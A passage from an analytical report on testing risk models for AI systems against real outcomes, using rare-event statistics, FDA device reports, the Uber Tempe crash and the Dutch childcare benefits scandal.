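Some harms are so rare that a hospital may never see one during its monitoring period. If each use has a probability *p* of causing the harm, and uses are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

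(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For a small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 300 uses without harm, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a hospital needs about 30,000 uses without harm. If harm occurs once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the hospital needs about 47,000 uses in total.

In the newborn ward, each infection counts as one use of the alarm. A unit like the one in St Louis, which had 21 infections in eleven months, would need about 130 years to show that the alarm causes fewer than one death per 1,000 infections. In principle, 130 units could show this in one year, but they would have to be similar to one another, and the Epic results show how much sites can differ.

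In the Nairobi study, Korom and colleagues report no case among 20,589 visits with the tool in which its advice actively caused harm. If staff would have noticed every such case, then by the same bound the true rate is probably below 1 in 6,900 visits. At Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year, that could still mean up to 58 harmed patients annually.

Early in the tool's use, Penda's quality team audited 99 outputs and rated none as unsafe, which gives an upper bound of about 3% on the rate of unsafe outputs. That bound holds only if the team would have recognised any unsafe outputs in the sample. A later review of records from the same year found harmful advice in 7.8% of them. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 99 is about 1 in 3,000, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The later reviewers probably applied a stricter standard or noticed more.

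The 3/n rule also requires someone to decide whether the tool caused each harm, which is difficult when the same harm also occurs without it. In the Nairobi trial, 14 patients in the group with the tool died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool, but they could not have detected a slight increase in the risk of death from individual cases. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. Until a study that large is done, the hospital can learn more from earlier steps in the pathway, such as how often harmful advice reaches the final notes, because these events are common enough to count.

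### Matching a hazard list to what happened

Rismani and colleagues found twelve unsafe control actions for the Dutch newborn alarm, including a late alarm and too many alarms. Both problems later appeared in other systems. Kamran and colleagues found alerts that came after doctors already had their own suspicions, and Penda's advice arrived after decisions had been made. The second Epic predictor needed 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case within 12 hours.

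These matches suggest that the list contains realistic hazards, but they are weak evidence that the method can predict what will go wrong. "Late alarm" is broad enough to cover a slow server, a missing blood count and a predictor that waits for a doctor's order, which all need different remedies. An analyst could write "no alarm when risk is high" without thinking of muting, yet a muted alert would match that entry. The warfarin workshops raised the same problem of deciding what counts as a match.

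A stricter test would require analysts to name the mechanism and its expected frequency before launch. A prediction such as "advice will arrive after the decision in 5% to 10% of visits, because the software slows down at busy times" could clearly be proved wrong. Researchers would then count the problems that the analysts predicted correctly, the predicted problems that never appeared, and the problems that nobody predicted. Automatic monitoring of the listed hazards would not be enough to find the unpredicted problems. Penda discovered its slowdown by sending people to every clinic to watch how clinicians used the tool.

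## Incident reports and accident investigations

Incident reports and accident investigations collect harms that a single hospital ward would see once in decades but that may happen somewhere in the country every year. Analysts can use these records in two ways. They can check whether a risk model would have included the pathway that led to a documented harm, and one well-investigated case is enough to expose a gap in the model. They can also try to estimate how often a pathway occurs, which requires a count of uses as well as a count of harms. The available records on AI are much better suited to checking models than to estimating frequencies.

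### Reports on medical devices

In the United States, medical device manufacturers must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could do so. Hospitals and importers have reporting duties too, and anyone else may report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

The first systematic analysis of reports on machine-learning devices covered 266 events from January 2015 to October 2021 and classified each by its main cause.

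| Main problem | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Device captured no data | 203 | 76% |
| Device captured faulty data | 15 | 6% |
| Algorithm gave a wrong or inaccurate result | 25 | 9% |
| User chose wrong settings or made a slip | 11 | 4% |
| User relied on the device for something it was not meant to do | 7 | 3% |

The first two rows cover the 82% of events classed as data problems, but most of the failures in the top row were mechanical, such as a scanner that stopped or moved unexpectedly. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Only the 15 reports in the second row involve bad data reaching the algorithm, as with the slipped oxygen probe.

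Patients came to harm in 43 events, or 16%. The share of reports involving harm was about four times as high for use problems (10 of 18) as for device problems (33 of 248). This does not show that misuse is four times as dangerous, because manufacturers must report some malfunctions that hurt nobody, while a user who misreads a result has little reason to tell anyone if no harm follows.

Five of the use problems involved a home heart monitor that detects irregular rhythms. The users were having heart attacks, which the monitor cannot detect, and it reported a normal rhythm. One user delayed seeking help as a result. The rhythm readings may well have been correct, in which case an accuracy test would have found nothing wrong. The newborn ward's risk model contains a similar pathway, in which a doctor is reassured because an alarm has not sounded.

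Later studies found more reports, but their results were no clearer. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. They classed 91% as malfunctions and 9% as injuries. Two were deaths, and both of those reports indicated that the device was not to blame. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports. The paper also attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but the four largest product categories in its table add up to 82%. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* gives a third count of events, with 489 for 36 of 691 devices, including 30 injuries and one death.

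Recalls provide another record. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled by August 2024. Of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem, 12 had been recalled (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (4%). After adjustment for other factors, devices with a usage problem were recalled at about three times the rate of the others, with an uncertainty range from no difference to eleven times the rate. Ren and colleagues conclude that usage problems were the most common trigger for recalls, but their data show only that the two occurred in the same devices. In another study, described by MedTech Dive, the most common reasons for recall were diagnostic or measurement errors.

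### The death in Tempe

An investigation of a single accident can trace a pathway much further than a database entry can. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own records. This account draws on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and Macrae's *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), which reanalysed the crash using 48 public documents.

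| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | The classification switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each change discards the history used to predict her path |
| 1.5 | The software treats her as a stationary object and slightly adjusts the car's course |
| 1.2 | The software identifies an emergency but holds back for one second in case it is a false alarm |
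| 0.2 | An alarm sounds; the software does not brake hard, because its design leaves unavoidable crashes to the human operator |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

*Data and AI model.* The sensors detected Herzberg in time, so the system would have passed a test of detection alone. A classification test would have revealed the fault only if it included someone pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Neither test would have shown that a change of label in one component erased the history that another component needed. The one-second delay and the limit on braking both worked as designed. Uber had added the delay to reduce sudden braking for false alarms.

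The operator was supposed to take over in an emergency, but a television show was streaming on her phone, and she had looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The software delayed braking for one second and gave her no warning during that time.

*Organisation.* Five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at the operators but rarely checked the recordings. It also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. According to Fortune (2019), the unit running the tests had neither a separate safety division nor a formal safety plan.

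Before the crash, Uber had the facts it needed to include this pathway in a risk model. It trained operators to look out for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators met them regularly, but the software had no way to assume that such a pedestrian was trying to cross. An analyst who combined these facts would have seen that safety depended on one person watching the road for hours. Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023), in *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, argue that systems like this need an assurance case showing that design and operational controls have reduced the risk as far as possible. Such a case would have needed evidence that a lone operator stays alert, and the camera recordings could have provided evidence against this.

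Uber's driving record could not have shown that its cars were safe. They had driven this 11-mile circuit about 50,000 times. By the 3/n rule, that many laps without a death would still be compatible with one death every 17,000 laps, or about every 190,000 miles. The software also kept changing, so early laps were weak evidence about the version in use that night.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

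The harm in the Dutch case built up over years, as the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay large sums of childcare benefit. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority examined the use of nationality data, and a parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), examined the wider failure.

The pathway began with data that the tax authority should not have held or used in this way, including records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. An AI model scored applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Staff reviewed the applications with high scores. Amnesty International later reported that the staff were not told why an application had scored highly, which made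 the score hard for them to question.

The parliamentary committee found the gravest faults in what happened next. Under an "all or nothing" rule, parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the whole benefit. If a family had received €12,000 and could not account for €400, the authority could demand all €12,000 back. The law had no hardship clause, and the highest administrative court upheld the strict reading until 2019.

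Comparing error rates by nationality could have exposed the discrimination in the scores, but no test of the AI model would have revealed the problem with the repayment rule. An accuracy test would count the family with €400 missing as a success, because its application did contain an error. The size of the loss came from the law and how officials and judges applied it.

The algorithm was also only one of the ways families came under suspicion. Many were suspected because investigators were looking into their childcare agency, so the number of victims doesn't measure how often a risk score led to harm. As with the welfare tool Avola, outsiders saw problems that the organisation had not dealt with. In 2017, the National Ombudsman published a report on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families, so an analyst building a risk model that year could have found the pathway to harm in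 a public document.

### How far to trust an investigation's list of causes

Investigators can agree on the facts of an accident and still disagree about its causes. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, and listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's own actions as contributing factors. Macrae sorts the sources of risk into structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or failed to know) and cultural groups, without singling out one cause. The probable cause alone might lead a company to install a camera to watch the operator, while Macrae's analysis might lead it to also stop releasing untested software onto public roads.

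Formal methods are meant to make such judgements more consistent. AcciMap lays out causes by level, from government down to equipment. STAMP-CAST applies the control-and-feedback thinking behind STPA to accidents that have already happened. AcciNet is a newer systems method. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) compared results from all three with an expert analysis, using the signal-detection scoring already described for hazard lists. The methods had similar, moderate scores, which the researchers judged unsatisfactory.

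Checking a risk model against an investigation's list of causes can make an accurate model look wrong. Suppose an accident had 20 real causes, and the investigators found 12 of them and added four that played no part. A model containing exactly the 20 real causes would appear to miss four of the 16 on the investigators' list and to raise eight false alarms. The recorded facts of a case, such as the 5.6 seconds at Tempe, are a firmer basis for comparison than a list of causes.

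Hindsight is another problem, because once people know how an accident happened, the warning signs stand out from the hundreds of other concerns the organisation had at the time. Fixes benefit from hindsight too. Fortune reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The engineers already knew which crash the software had to avoid, so this shows that they fixed a known fault but not that the software would cope with the next unusual pedestrian.

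Investigators also see a biased selection of events. Macrae cites a police calculation that Herzberg would have crossed safely in front of the car if she had walked another 2.1 feet, which takes about half a second. If she had, the same failures in the software, the car and the company might have left only a log entry.

### Why reports do not give rates

To turn reports into a rate, an analyst needs to know how often people use a device and what share of the harms they report. Suppose a database holds ten reports of harm from an alarm. If hospitals report between 5% and 50% of such harms, the true number is between 20 and 200. If they used the alarm between 100,000 and a million times, the rate could be from 1 in 50,000 uses to 1 in 500. That hundredfold range is too wide for the analyst to choose between most remedies.

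Comparing products by their number of reports is also unreliable because, as Babic and colleagues point out, a company may have many reports because it is unusually diligent. They also describe a patient-monitoring platform with only two reports, both of a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people. For a risk model of a hospital alarm, those two reports may be more useful than hundreds about faulty test strips.

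Some AI failures never become reports because no single case looks wrong. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 have it. The device is badly miscalibrated, but a doctor who sees one healthy patient with a score of 80% can't know that, since one in five such patients would be healthy even if it were calibrated. A tool that doctors find useless and ignore is also unlikely to lead to a report.

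It is often unclear whether AI played any part in an event. The analysis of 266 reports excluded blood glucose meters for lack of evidence that they used machine learning, yet a glucose monitor accounted for 29% of the reports in the later study by Babic and colleagues. The problem is likely to persist. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 authorised devices, a quarter of them imaging systems in which AI typically plays a supporting role, such as reducing noise. If one of these scanners jams, the report may count as an AI incident even though the AI was not involved.

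Records of cyberattacks have the same problems. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe noted that developers may publicise successes more than failures, that estimates of damage vary widely between sources, and that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not record whether AI was involved.

### What a record needs for backtesting

Backtesting means running a risk model on a past period, using only what people knew at the start of it, and comparing its predictions with what followed. An analyst could do a rough version for the Tempe crash by going back to October 2017, when Uber removed the second operator, and listing the pathways to harm that documents from the time supported. But a single death can show only whether the list included the pathway that led to it, not how many of the other entries were false alarms.

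A proper backtest needs records of ordinary use as well as of harm. Existing reports often lack even the basics. In the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues studied, the location of the event was always missing, and the date was missing in 32%. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, propose following each problem through five stages: a weakness in the data or design, the AI's behaviour, the human response, the resulting decision and the harm. They also recommend counting harms and near misses per use. For the sepsis alarm, records that support backtesting would contain roughly the following:

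| What to record | Example from the ward | Why the backtest needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uses, including uneventful ones | Infections in monitored infants | To turn counts into rates |
| Software version and settings | Alarm threshold; date of last retraining | To avoid mixing different systems |
| Input and output | Oxygen reading two hours old; blank screen | To tell a data fault from an algorithm fault |
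| Human response, with times | Nurse examined the infant at 03:40 | To measure reliance and delay |
| Safeguards that worked | Nurse noticed the loose probe | To estimate how often each barrier holds |
| Outcome, and who judged the AI's part in it | Late treatment; two independent reviewers | To make attribution open to challenge |
| When each fact became known | Probe fault found a week later | To keep hindsight out of the test |

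The software version matters in an incident report because AI products change after release. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 45% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates. The safeguards that worked are the easiest item to leave out, because nobody investigates when nothing goes wrong. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, a study of AI in healthcare, argues that explaining safety requires looking at what protects people as well as what endangers them.

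Companies and hospitals may not volunteer such records if they could be sued over them. Participants in the workshop suggested legal protection for those who report in good faith and a trusted third party to hold the data. Their example was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs separately from the aviation regulator. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also report every three months on changes to the training data or the conditions of use. These reports would reveal some problems before anyone was harmed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists a grant to Macrae for work on how to investigate AI incidents.

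Records of uneventful cases help analysts check a predicted rate. Suppose a risk model written in January predicts that 10% of infections will have stale data, and 20 similar wards record all 400 of their infections over the following year. The analyst would expect about 40 with stale data, and chance alone would rarely produce fewer than 28 or more than 52. If the wards record 60, the prediction was too low. But if they had filed reports only when an infant came to harm, the analyst might have eight reports of stale data and no way to tell whether the 10% prediction was accurate.
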